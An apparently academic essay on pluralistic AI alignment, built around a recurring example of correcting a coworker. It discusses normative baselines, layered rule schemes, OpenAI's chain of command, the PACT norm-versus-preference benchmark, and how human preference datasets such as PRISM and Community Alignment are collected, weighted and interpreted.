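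Dönmez and Falenska note that even theories with a minimal universal morality allow groups to interpret and rank concerns such as harm and fairness differently. A modest baseline is therefore easier to defend across cultures. For example, a baseline that forbids false statements but permits hints and silence is compatible with both direct and indirect ways of correcting a coworker. Requiring full candour would favour the direct ones.

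### Applying a rule to a hard case

A rule such as "avoid harm" settles easy cases, like whether to correct a coworker who gives the wrong drug dose. But suppose the coworker gives the wrong sales forecast, and the team will use it that afternoon. A public correction may humiliate the coworker, while waiting may lead to a bad decision that costs someone else their bonus. Either choice risks harm, and the rule doesn't specify how to compare the two harms.

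Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, to argue that this is a general problem. A principle doesn't determine which facts matter, how broadly to read it or how much weight it has against another principle. Razeghi cites research by Buyl and colleagues that sorts preference data by whether the stated principles agree, conflict or leave the choice undecided. A large share of cases fall into the last two groups, and annotators sometimes disagree even when all the principles favour the same response. A developer can therefore publish good principles and still leave annotators to decide what they mean in practice.

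Gert would accept much of this. He thinks informed, impartial and rational people can disagree permanently about whom morality protects, how to rank harms, how people would behave if a practice were allowed, and what counts as breaking a rule. For example, people who agree on the facts about speed limits may still disagree about how much freedom to give up to prevent some deaths. But people who disagree in these ways can agree that many other answers are unacceptable, so a baseline can be useful without settling every case.

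Razeghi's answer is to make interpretation open to review. Courts explain their decisions, and developers could similarly record why one principle prevailed over another, write more specific rules for particular contexts and check whether annotators apply them consistently. They should also examine what the model writes itself, because tests on ready-made responses can miss how it interprets a rule. Let TV be the total variation distance between the ready-made responses and the model's own, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. If a violation score runs from 0 to L, Razeghi's bound is:

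difference in average violation ≤ 2 × L × TV

Suppose TV is 0.1, each response scores 0 or 1, and 2% of the ready-made responses break a rule. Under the bound, the model could break that rule in up to 22% of its own responses. Because the scores can't be negative, a tighter standard bound without the factor of 2 also applies, but it still allows up to 12%.

### Who writes the floor?

Even if everyone agreed that there should be a normative baseline, someone would have to write it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes law as one legitimate source of rules for AI. Legislatures and courts are more accountable than a company's annotators, but laws differ between countries and can be unjust. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the baseline with their reasons for it and let affected communities challenge it. They think benchmarks, audits and safety institutes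 already govern the baseline in practice, but that won't reassure people who had no say in them.

Another option is to let the public write the rules. In October 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on them, and the company trained a model on the resulting list, called a "constitution". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed at least as well as the one trained on the company's own list. But the principles that most participants chose also governed the model's answers to people who had rejected them.

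*Beyond Preferences* (2026) tested parts of such a process by recruiting 101 people online to judge two constitutions that algorithms had written. Fifty-one people compared the full documents, and 50 rated individual principles. Those who compared the documents said separately which one they preferred for themselves and which they preferred for governing AI for the US population. That distinction is valuable because someone may want a blunt assistant without wanting to impose one on everybody. But the participants reviewed finished texts and didn't deliberate with each other.

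*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public keep revising a constitution and mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that a majority doesn't erase lasting disagreement. In simulations, the process withstood bad faith from half of the citizens. But the simulations assumed that 75% of the deliberative body's members had good intentions, which a real process would somehow have to ensure.

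Gert thinks voting is a morally acceptable way to choose between acceptable options, but a vote can't make an option acceptable, because a majority can vote to unjustifiably take away a minority's freedom. On this view, the public could decide whether an assistant may help a parent pay the nurse, but no majority could authorise the assistant to help cheat strangers.

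## Combining the levels, and which gives way when they conflict

Users know best how long an answer they want, norms protect the people users deal with, and a normative baseline protects strangers whom neither the user nor the local community may care about. Layered alignment tries to keep these advantages by ranking the levels. The baseline applies to everyone, local norms (the situational and cultural levels combined) apply within its limits, and an assistant adapts to its user only within the limits that both set.

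### Two versions of layering

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, proposed an early version before widely used chatbots adapted to individual users. They expected personalisation to be useful but worried that, without limits, people would end up using models with very different political values and become more divided. They suggested three tiers of rules, in which a lower tier can never override a higher one. The rules can prohibit content, such as hate speech, or require it, such as several views on whether to legalise cannabis. Within these rules, a user could have a rude or sarcastic assistant but not a racist one.

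Dönmez and Falenska recommend a similar order, but they fill the layers differently.

| Layer | Kirk and colleagues | Dönmez and Falenska |
|---|---|---|
| Top | No responses that are very likely illegal under national or supranational law | No serious harm, deception or coercion, anywhere |
| Middle | Whatever the company behind the model or the app requires or restricts | Local norms of interaction |
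| Bottom | The user's wishes | The user's wishes |

Kirk and colleagues sort rules by who sets them. The company that provides the model must block illegal content. That company, or another that builds on its model, may add its own rules, and the user decides the rest. The content that must be blocked therefore varies by country, and a local norm counts only if a company adopts it or the user asks for it. Dönmez and Falenska sort rules by social scale, which guarantees local norms a place but leaves open who identifies them.

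The difference matters in the coworker case. If the user's employer runs the assistant and has told it to recommend private feedback, the user can't change that under Kirk and colleagues' tiers. If the user pays for a general-purpose assistant at home, they can probably change what it recommends, even though the office and its customs are the same.

### Norm against preference

In the coworker case, the normative baseline rules out lying about the figure or keeping quiet about a wrong drug dose, but it usually allows either a public correction or a private word. The choice between those two has to be based on the other levels.

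Dönmez and Falenska place personalisation "within those bounds". Read strictly, this means the assistant follows the local norm in every conflict. It recommends a private word and personalises only what the norm leaves open, such as how frank to be. The user's values could then never justify breaking with custom, even in an office where only senior men may correct others publicly.

On a looser reading, the norm is a default that users can switch off. The user's preference then overrides the norm whenever the two conflict, and the norm matters only when the user hasn't expressed a preference. Individualists could accept this without conceding much.

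A developer might prefer a middle option, where norms bind if they protect someone other than the user and otherwise serve as defaults. The norm of private correction protects the coworker's standing, so it would bind. But this coworker might prefer to hear about mistakes immediately. Norms can also conflict, since people in the country may prefer to hint at mistakes while colleagues at a launch check expect everyone to speak up. Layering doesn't determine which of these norms counts as the local one.

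### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI ranks instructions by their source in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. Instructions from the platform, meaning OpenAI, come first, then those from developers who build products on the models, then those from users. OpenAI calls this order the chain of command in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. According to the same post, most of the Model Spec consists of guidelines that users and developers can override.

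Some limits are fixed. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that stays within safe limits. Its examples of harmful instructions include requests for self-harm instructions and for advice that would help someone commit violence. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), every policy and instruction has an authority level, and the hard safety boundaries take priority if a user asks for help making a bomb. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update covering topics such as relationships with teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, but mention no change to the chain of command.

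The chain resembles Kirk and colleagues' tiers more than Dönmez and Falenska's layers, because it ranks the parties who give instructions. In the coworker case, a developer's instruction to recommend private feedback would outrank the user's wish to speak up. Without such an instruction, the user's wish would normally prevail over a guideline that users can override. An office custom that nobody has turned into an instruction could still affect the advice, but only through the guidelines or the model's own judgment.

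### How models choose

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) uses the coworker case to introduce PACT, a test of the conflict that layering leaves unresolved. PACT presents a situation in which an "actor" deals with a "receiver" whose country sets the local norm, and the model must decide whether the actor should follow that norm or a personal preference. At a meal in India, for instance, the norm is to wait for the host to begin, but the actor would rather eat while the food is hot.

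The norms come from two existing collections. NormAd-ETI contains 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, and CultureAtlas, drawn from Wikipedia, supplied another 4,007 usable situations from 149 countries. GPT-4o wrote a conflicting preference for each norm, based on convenience, habit or personal values, and four annotators judged 96% of a sample of 200 to be plausible. Borah and colleagues then varied whether the actor came from the receiver's country, a nearby one or a distant one, and whether each person was younger or older, male or female. The three options for the actor's country and 16 combinations of age and gender turn the 6,640 situations into 318,720 test items.

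They also varied who wanted what, and the table shows how often models allowed the personal preference in each of three configurations. The Llama figures come from NormAd-ETI and the DeepSeek figures from CultureAtlas, so figures can be compared within a column but not between columns. The last column averages the larger models that Borah and colleagues tested as a check.

| Who prefers to depart from the norm | In the coworker case | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek 7B | Larger models |
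|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the actor | The user wants to speak up, but the coworker wants a private word | 35.4% | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| Only the receiver | The user wants to wait, but the coworker would rather hear it openly | 37.2% | 0.8% | 8.7% |
| Both | Both prefer an open correction | 75.0% | 61.0% | 26.2% |

In the last row, where both people preferred to ignore the norm, the larger models still followed it about three-quarters of the time. This can be reasonable, since a norm may protect onlookers or the rest of the team. But if a norm binds only when it protects someone other than the user, a model should at least check whether anyone else is affected.

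The models also weren't more willing to allow strong preferences than weak ones. Borah and colleagues sorted the preferences by keyword and found that models allowed 23.5% of those involving matters like health, safety or privacy, and 24.4% of those involving minor convenience. The stronger preferences may have conflicted with more serious norms, which would hide some sensitivity to the stakes.

### Differences between models and countries

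The main test covered GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, and five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On CultureAtlas, Mistral allowed the preference in 0.8% of cases and Llama in 34.2%. For GPT-5.4-mini, Borah and colleagues report 28.3% in one place and 36.8% in another for what appears to be the same test.

Some models seem to favour norms or preferences only in certain material. DeepSeek allowed 23.8% of preferences on CultureAtlas but 2.1% on NormAd-ETI, while OLMo allowed 3.2% on CultureAtlas and 20.7% on NormAd-ETI. Larger versions of the five open models, with 24 to 70 billion parameters, allowed preferences at rates within five percentage points of the smaller versions. None of these models was among the most capable in 2026, so the results may not hold for the assistants most people use.

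Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made Llama much more willing to allow preferences and Mistral much less. Companies may therefore have already decided, perhaps without intending to, how far a user's preferences can depart from custom. A short instruction doesn't easily change the balance. When Borah and colleagues told models to balance norms and preferences, DeepSeek's rate rose from 16.0% to 23.8%, but the other models' rates moved by only about one point.

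Borah and colleagues report that country affected the choice by an average of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for age and 0.7 for gender. Differences between individual countries can be much larger, with models allowing 2.7% of preferences in one and 35.2% in another. Llama allowed preferences most often in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least often in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. An assistant that did this in practice would give users in Bangladesh less say over their own conduct than users in Australia.

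But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Borah and colleagues could change a person's age or gender and leave everything else the same, while changing the receiver's country also changes the norm. One country's items may be about tipping and another's about religious dress. They acknowledge that the country effects partly reflect the kinds of norms tested for each country. So the 7.8 points don't show that models treat the same norm as more binding in some countries.

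Changing only the actor's home country gives a cleaner comparison. On average, models allowed for preferences least often when the actor was a local (12.2%) and more often when the actor was a foreigner (up to 16.7%). That seems reasonable if foreigners can be excused for not knowing the custom, but locals are the most likely to know when a custom is negotiable.

### What people would do and what they consider appropriate

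Borah and colleagues also recruited 200 people online in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person read seven of 63 situations and said, for each, what they would do as the actor and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The second question comes close to what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation. The table shows how often people chose the personal preference.

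| Participants' country | Would do it themselves | Most would consider it appropriate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 |

The gap can be much wider for a single custom. In one Brazilian example, 80% thought most people would expect a guest to accept coffee as a sign of hospitality, but only 20% would have accepted it themselves when it was late and they wanted to avoid caffeine. An assistant that enforced the norm would give most of these people advice they wouldn't follow. In the United States and South Africa, people were on average stricter with themselves than they thought others would be, which doesn't fit the simple idea that people in individualistic countries put themselves first and those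 in collectivist countries defer to the group.

The question about appropriateness may have been partly leading. The instructions that Borah and colleagues reproduce told participants that Choice A followed the local expectation and Choice B the actor's preference, but elsewhere the researchers write that the letters had no fixed meaning. If participants did see those labels, some may have called an action appropriate simply because it was labelled as expected.

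People agreed least about situations set in their own country. For each situation and demographic group, Borah and colleagues calculated the share who chose the more popular answer. It averaged about 80–81% for the participants' own country, 89–91% for a nearby country and 88–89% for a distant one. Borah and colleagues suggest that people see more variety at home and defer to a stated norm abroad. For instance, everyone in one group said they would take off their shoes in an Afghan home, though only 83% thought most people would consider this appropriate.

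Local norms look most uniform to outsiders, which is a problem for any strict ranking of norms over preferences. A developer who asked people abroad about the custom in the user's office might get a clear answer that the user's own colleagues would dispute.

However, the agreement figures depend on group size. Five people who answered at random would agree 69% of the time on this measure, because at least three must always choose the same answer. Percentages such as 20%, 80% and 83.3% in the examples suggest that many groups had only five or six members. Borah and colleagues don't report the group sizes, but if the groups judging their own country were larger, that alone would lower their agreement.

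The total number of judgments is also unclear. Two hundred people answering two questions about each of seven situations would give 2,800 judgments, but the paper reports 4,098 after filtering. Borah and colleagues mention in the appendix that participants also rated how important the norm and the preference were. Counting these ratings would give up to 5,600, so 4,098 could be what remained after removing invalid or missing answers. But they don't say that the ratings are included, and the analysis uses only the two choices. Until someone explains the difference, the significance tests deserve some caution.

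### What PACT can't settle

Borah and colleagues treat neither choice as correct, so the test can show that Mistral defers to norms far more than Llama, but not which of them gives better advice. The human answers don't show which advice is better either. In one case about a crowded bus in Argentina, 73% of people would have stayed in their seat for comfort, while the models always recommended offering it, which may still be the better advice. The models were also poor at recognising which situations divide people, with a correlation of at most 0.24.

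The forced choice leaves out answers a good adviser would often give. An assistant could suggest that the user say "let's double-check that number" in the meeting and explain the error afterwards, which partly respects both the norm and the preference. It could also ask how the coworker usually takes criticism. Borah and colleagues recognise that real decisions often involve compromise, negotiation or explanation. A model that always chose the norm in the forced choice might still handle an open question well.

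In addition, the test only covers what the actor should do. Layering also needs a rule for whether the assistant should help a user who decides otherwise, and PACT provides no evidence on that question.

### Disputes over the boundaries

Critics of layering can object that people disagree about which layer a case belongs to. In one PACT situation, an American woman visiting a family in Afghanistan is about to go out with them. The local norm is to wear a hijab that covers her hair, but she would rather wear a loose scarf around her neck. Borah and colleagues present this as a conflict between a norm and a personal preference. Someone else might see a woman's freedom to choose her clothes as part of the normative baseline, and a religious believer might see modesty as a duty that no preference can override. These two could accept the same ranking of the layers and still disagree about what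 she should wear.

The coworker case has a milder form of the same problem. Gert counts mental pain as a harm, so a humiliating correction could violate the floor. But if a little embarrassment is enough to violate it, the floor will decide almost every office dispute and the other layers will rarely matter. There has to be a threshold, and people from places with different attitudes to losing face will probably set it differently.

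Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully specified which rules belong in which tier. They put content that is already illegal in the top tier, but otherwise leave companies to find their own principles. They also suggest that personalised models might express different political views within liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism. This limit is itself a political position, though an easy one to defend, and people who reject liberal democracy for reasons other than fascism are unlikely to consider it neutral.

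Layering is still useful in clear cases, such as the bomb, the drug dose and the length of an answer. But the ranking only helps once someone has assigned a case to a layer, and in a disputed case, that assignment largely decides the outcome.

### Who draws the lines

Whoever draws the boundaries also gains power over everyone who has to work within them. Kirk and colleagues call this "both an opportunity and a threat". A restriction set by the provider of a widely used model applies to every product built on that model and every user of those products. They compare this to app stores and hosting services, which can influence what happens on other companies' platforms by threatening to remove those platforms.

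The same concern applies to OpenAI's chain of command. The blogger thezvi points out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version of the spec placed some rules above and outside the chain, whereas the later one put all of them inside it. Anyone who controls the platform level can therefore change the other rules. The company's aims include preventing serious harm and "maintaining OpenAI's license to operate", so a rule that protects the public may have the same authority as one that protects the company, and users can't override either.

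A supporter of layering can reply that someone has to set the limits under any approach. A company that trains on average preferences also decides what the average user gets, and published layers at least let people see and criticise the decision. Kirk and colleagues assume that companies will act in good faith, either to keep their users or because regulators force them to. They also recognise that top-down control has gaps, because anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an open model without the restrictions.

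But publishing the rules doesn't give the people they affect a say in them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that alignment is mainly a problem of governance, because a system can serve one group well at the expense of another. LaCroix distinguishes the developers and companies behind a system from the people it affects. In predictive policing, for example, the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the model. He wants institutions that let affected people contest how a system's objectives are set and how it is evaluated.

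In the chain of command, OpenAI, the developer and the user can all give the assistant instructions, but the coworker can't. The coworker depends on the platform's rules, the employer's instructions to the assistant and the user's consideration. If the employer let staff challenge its instructions, the coworker could at least ask it to make private feedback the rule, or to allow an exception to that rule. That wouldn't help someone whose colleague asks for advice at home, using an assistant the employer doesn't control.

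## Whose judgments the data contain

The coworker can't give the assistant instructions, but people in the coworker's position could still influence it if developers collected their judgments for training. It's often hard to tell whether developers have done so. In the research that Dönmez and Falenska reviewed, many papers never define the population they are meant to represent, and safety researchers often take their standards from existing datasets without checking whether those standards suit other people. Each label is also usually the product of several people and at least one model.

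### One label and its sources

Take a single entry from the coworker case, where response B, which advises a private word, beat response A, which advises speaking up.

| Source | What it contributed | Level it represents |
|---|---|---|
| The developer who wrote the guidelines | The standard, such as "prefer advice that spares other people embarrassment" | Whichever level the developer had in mind, often unstated |
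| The rater | The choice, and a reading of whatever the guidelines leave open | With guidelines, mainly the developer's standard; without them, mainly the rater's own preference |
| The model that wrote A and B | The options | None directly, only habits left over from earlier training |
| An AI judge, if there was one | The choice, in place of the rater's | A written principle, as read by a model trained on other people's judgments |

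A rater who follows that guideline will pick B even if they would speak up themselves. A thousand such labels mostly reflect how clearly the developer wrote the guideline and reveal very little about what people think of public correction.

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects. They argue that labelling data is a form of measurement. A team defines a concept, builds an instrument to capture it and applies the instrument. The team should then check the result, but many teams check only whether the annotators agree. Agreement is evidence that a measurement can be repeated, but it isn't evidence that the measurement captures the intended concept, because annotators can agree by all following the same flawed instructions.

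Harvey and colleagues also distinguish five sources of trouble in annotations: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Clearer guidelines can fix ambiguity. But if raters disagree about the coworker because some value frankness and others value tact, stricter guidelines would only replace their views with the developer's.

Even without guidelines, the wording of the question affects which level of judgment the answer reflects. "Which advice would you follow?" and "Which advice is appropriate here?" could produce different training data from the same people, much as the two questions in Borah and colleagues' survey drew different answers. The topic also matters. Their participants leaned towards custom most in a few areas, including workplace etiquette, and were more divided on gift-giving and privacy.

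AI feedback replaces the human rater in this step with a model. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, the model compares two responses against a written principle, and its choices become training data. The developer can specify the intended level of judgment in the principle, but how the model applies the principle depends on its own training, which usually includes earlier human ratings. The people who gave those ratings still influence the label, though nobody can say which of them did or how much.

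AI judges also make mistakes. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o decide which of two responses better expressed a particular value. On 120 comparisons that they had labelled by hand, it was right 85.8% of the time for secular versus traditional values and 78.3% of the time for self-expression versus survival values (autonomy versus economic and physical security). Each mistake adds an opinion to the data that perhaps nobody holds, unlike a person's unusual answer, which is at least a real opinion.

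### Who the raters have been

Early pools of raters were small. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI relied on about 40 contractors, chosen partly because their answers matched those of its own researchers. In the same year, Anthropic released HH, a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness for which 115 people made an average of almost 1,500 comparisons each. The table uses figures compiled by Zhang and colleagues.

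| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Can users of the data link choices to individual raters? | No | Yes | Yes |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited their 1,500 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalised training, explains that the British and American samples of 300 people each matched quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. No other country had such a sample. All participants had to be fluent in English. Over 65% were white, according to Agarwal and colleagues, and 94% of those counted under the Middle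 East were from Israel.

PRISM's participants filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then held about six conversations with a selection of 21 models, on topics of their choice, and rated the responses on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They received no guidelines on what makes a response good, so PRISM comes closer than most datasets to recording individual preferences.

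Even so, what participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for choosing a model in conversation. They mostly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, but were divided on whether a model should reflect their values. Answers to that question varied widely, with an average of 54 out of 100.

The raters also influenced which questions the dataset covers. Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. A developer who recruits mostly Americans therefore collects the questions Americans tend to ask as well as their judgments.

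The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among African participants. Some of this may be chance, because Kirk and colleagues also found that rankings from random groups of 100 people were very unstable. A firmer result is that no model came close to pleasing everyone. Participants compared up to four models at the start of each conversation, and even the model that did best in the US sample was the favourite only 45% of the time.

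Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues' dataset, covers fewer countries in more depth. Its raters live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, which leaves out all of Africa and East Asia. A data-labelling platform hired them for $28–90 an hour, and they went through training before they started. They explained their choice in their own words for 44% of the comparisons.

At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts in the dataset, which may be its most useful feature for telling the levels apart. HH and PRISM have one rater per prompt, so a preference for the private word could be one person's quirk or something that everyone in their country takes for granted. With ten raters, a developer can begin to tell which it is, although shared guidelines or training could also make the raters agree.

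### Options that raters never see

Raters can only choose among the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, a religious rater can still pick the kindest, but their preference for a religious reply won't appear in the data. Likewise, if every response in the coworker case advises a private word, a rater who believes in speaking up can judge only the phrasing.

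To find out how often this happens, the researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Each came with three responses, two leaning towards opposite ends of a dimension of values and one balanced between them. The polling company YouGov showed 20 prompts to each of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants chose among the three responses and an ordinary one from Llama 3.3.

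Separately, 21 models answered the same prompts freely. In English, nearly all of their average scores fell on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of participants scored within the range the models covered. In Hindi, some models' scores moved towards traditional and survival values.

The 41% figure probably exaggerates the gap. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, so if the prompts were evenly divided, each score is based on only about seven choices. People with identical, balanced tastes would still get different scores by chance. The main analysis also excluded every case where a participant preferred the ordinary Llama response, which removed some of the evidence that people prefer what models already do.

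A simpler count avoids both problems. When models wrote four responses to a prompt independently, at least one of the four expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, and survival values in 30%. Making the wording more random didn't reliably help. Asking a model to write all four at once and make them "represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

The set of responses that raters choose among affects what a model can learn. Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's opening prompts and had the GPT-4o judge act as a rater who always favoured one value. Models trained on its choices among PRISM's original responses expressed that value hardly more than before, even though 21 models had written those responses. When the responses came from the request for diverse values, the trained models beat their untrained versions in about 70–90% of comparisons. The experiment involved no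 human raters, so it shows what models can learn from the data but not what people want.

After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants chose between two responses from the same model. These responses were more alike than those in the first turn, and participants gave them closer scores. A small difference in scores can therefore mean either that the rater had no strong preference or that the responses were too similar to offer a real choice.

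For Community Alignment, a model was instructed to write three diverse opening responses, and the fourth was an ordinary Llama response. This is a clear improvement, but models still determine the range of views that raters can choose from. To catch views that models leave out, a developer could let raters write their own response when none of the options fits.

### Reweighting an unbalanced sample

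If a sample contains too many people from one group, a developer can give each of their answers less weight. Suppose 100 raters say whether they approve of an assistant that always recommends private correction. 80 belong to group X and 20 to group Y, but the population is half X and half Y.

| Group | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight per person | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 50% | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 70% |
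| Y | 20% | 50% | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 40% |

The raw and weighted results are:

raw approval = 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

weighted approval = 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

A developer who requires 60% approval would adopt the policy on the raw figure and reject it on the weighted one.

The correction has a price. Each Y rater now counts four times as much as an X rater, so the result depends heavily on 20 people. Survey researchers express the loss as an effective sample size:

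effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 100² / 156.25 = 64

The 100 raters now provide about as much information as 64 people from a balanced sample, so the margin of error is 25% wider. (The 64 matches the raw approval rate only by coincidence.) The alternative, using a balanced subset of the raters, also loses information. Community Alignment's subsets balanced for age, gender and ethnicity contain 2,215 of its 3,603 raters.

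Weighting assumes that the Y raters are typical of group Y, but they may not be if they are all English-speaking internet users who do paid surveys. If only 20% of group Y would approve, the correct overall figure is 45%, and the weighted result of 55% still wrongly shows a majority approving. Weighting also cannot correct for a group that has no raters in the sample.

Weighting also cannot undo the effect of a guideline that everybody followed or supply a response that nobody saw. To set the weights, the developer has to know the makeup of the relevant population, which depends on whether that population consists of users, employees or citizens.

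An unbalanced sample can still show fairly well which societies are more permissive than others. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models with a survey in which 25,422 people from 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours are in each of 10 situations. On average, 70% of a society's respondents were students. Yet across societies, the survey's averages on three values correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from nationally representative samples. But if students everywhere are more permissive than their parents, every average could be too high and the correlations would be just as strong.

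### Raters who state their standpoint

A developer can learn from demographic data that a rater is, say, a 40-year-old woman, but not whether this influenced her choice. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried a method they call reflexive annotating, in which raters describe the standpoint from which they judge while they are judging.

Thirty Prolific workers first named their ethnicity, gender and ability or disability, and noted how each had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a luxury skincare product. Next, they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with the parts of their identity that seemed relevant and explained why. Five later gave hour-long interviews.

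The part of a person's identity that mattered depended on the text. One Black woman tagged her gender when she objected to the job advertisement's mention of a male-dominated executive team, but her ethnicity when she read the skincare advertisement as treating darker skin as inferior. A fixed demographic profile wouldn't have shown which of the two mattered for each advertisement. Others reasoned from experiences they had only imagined. One man said he had never faced discrimination in hiring but could easily imagine how it would feel.

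Some raters noticed things they had missed. One called the job advertisement "very fair", then realised that its demand for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilinguals. If the first answer had been recorded in a dataset without this correction, it would have looked like a considered judgment.

The explanations could also reveal the level at which a rater judged, which a bare choice between responses A and B doesn't record.

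Arzberger and colleagues also report that some raters found this reflection difficult. One found it emotional to return to childhood memories, another felt guilty about her advantages as a white woman, and a third hesitated to share intimate information until she was reassured about her privacy. Some gave up on the reflection, including a man who wrote only "Women". Detailed accounts of identity can also make an anonymous person recognisable.

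Reflexive annotating is also slow, taking roughly ten times as long per rating as PRISM. Its participants took 32 minutes on average to rate two texts, while PRISM's took 70 minutes to fill in a survey and rate about 45 responses. Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving reflexive annotating for difficult or high-stakes cases.

It's not clear that the extra time produces better labels. The study had no comparison group that rated the texts in the ordinary way, and nobody trained a model on the results. The researchers chose texts full of cues about fairness and then asked people to connect their reactions to their identity, so some may have given a connection because the form required one. One rater criticised an advertisement mainly for excluding people on low incomes, yet tagged the passage with her gender. For most preference data, briefly asking raters whether they were thinking of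 themselves, the people in the setting or everyone might provide much of the benefit in far less time, though that would need testing.

### Users, affected people or the public

Even with better methods, developers have to decide whom to ask. Dönmez and Falenska distinguish end users, communities and people who are affected by a system without using it. Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to simulate what happens when one group picks its favourite of the 21 models and everybody has to use it. The US sample as a whole gave the chosen model a higher average rating when 100 white Americans chose than when a representative 100 did. A developer who looked only at that average would have preferred the all-white panel, even though its choice left the non-white participants worse off.

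The argument for sampling users is that they know what they need and have to live with the answers. As with personalisation, this argument is more convincing for length and style than for advice about other people. Kirk and colleagues warn that what participants want may conflict with other people's interests, or even with their own.

Asking the people affected would include the coworker. Arzberger and colleagues cite feminist philosophers who think that people on the margins often notice problems that others overlook. If so, their judgments would be more informative as well as fairer to include. But affected people have interests too. Someone who has just presented a wrong figure may prefer that nobody mention it, while colleagues who will rely on the figure are also affected and want it corrected. Affected people are also harder to find than users, because there is no list of the people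 a private conversation was about.

A sample of the general public doesn't require such a list. Anyone might one day be the user, the coworker or the person who relies on the figure, so the public is a reasonable choice for rules that apply to everyone. Polling companies also know how to reach it. But most respondents will never face some of the harms they are asked about, and they can easily outvote those who do.

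I would not expect any one of these samples to be enough for the coworker case. A developer could combine them by asking people who have recently corrected a colleague, people who have been corrected and people who only witnessed a correction. Answering would not give any of them control over the assistant. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in PRISM, whose participants could give their views on AI but had no power to change the models that companies release.

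## How disagreement between people is handled

Someone who has corrected a colleague, someone who has been corrected and someone who only watched may well disagree about what the assistant should advise. A developer who asks all three has to work out what their disagreement means before training on their answers.

### Why raters disagree

Raters may disagree about the coworker case because one of them made a mistake, the task is ambiguous, they read the situation differently or they hold different values. Which of these disagreements count as noise depends on the level the developer is targeting.

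| Cause | Example | Individual | Situational | Cultural | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater misreads the prompt and thinks the meeting is over | Noise | Noise | Noise | Noise |
| Ambiguous task | The prompt doesn't say whether the team will use the figure that day | Noise | Noise | Noise | Noise |
| Different readings | One rater sees a public correction as humiliating, another as routine | Signal | Signal | Signal, if populations differ | Mostly noise |
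| Different values | One rater ranks honesty first, another politeness | Signal | Mostly noise | Signal | Noise |

When raters disagree because a scenario is ambiguous, their answers reveal little about what they want, because they were in effect answering different questions. But the disagreement does suggest that the assistant should ask for the missing fact before giving advice. At the situational level, raters' personal values make the norm harder to identify, because a norm can bind people who would privately prefer to ignore it. At the universal level, a rater's tolerance for lying is no evidence that lying is acceptable. Whether a correction humiliates the coworker does matter if the baseline counts mental pain as harm, but the coworker's reaction would be better evidence of that than a vote among raters.

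When annotators make errors, Harvey and colleagues suggest retraining them, giving them feedback or filtering them out. When disagreement comes from subjectivity, they recommend better instructions, as they do for ambiguity, but this suits only a developer measuring a fixed standard.

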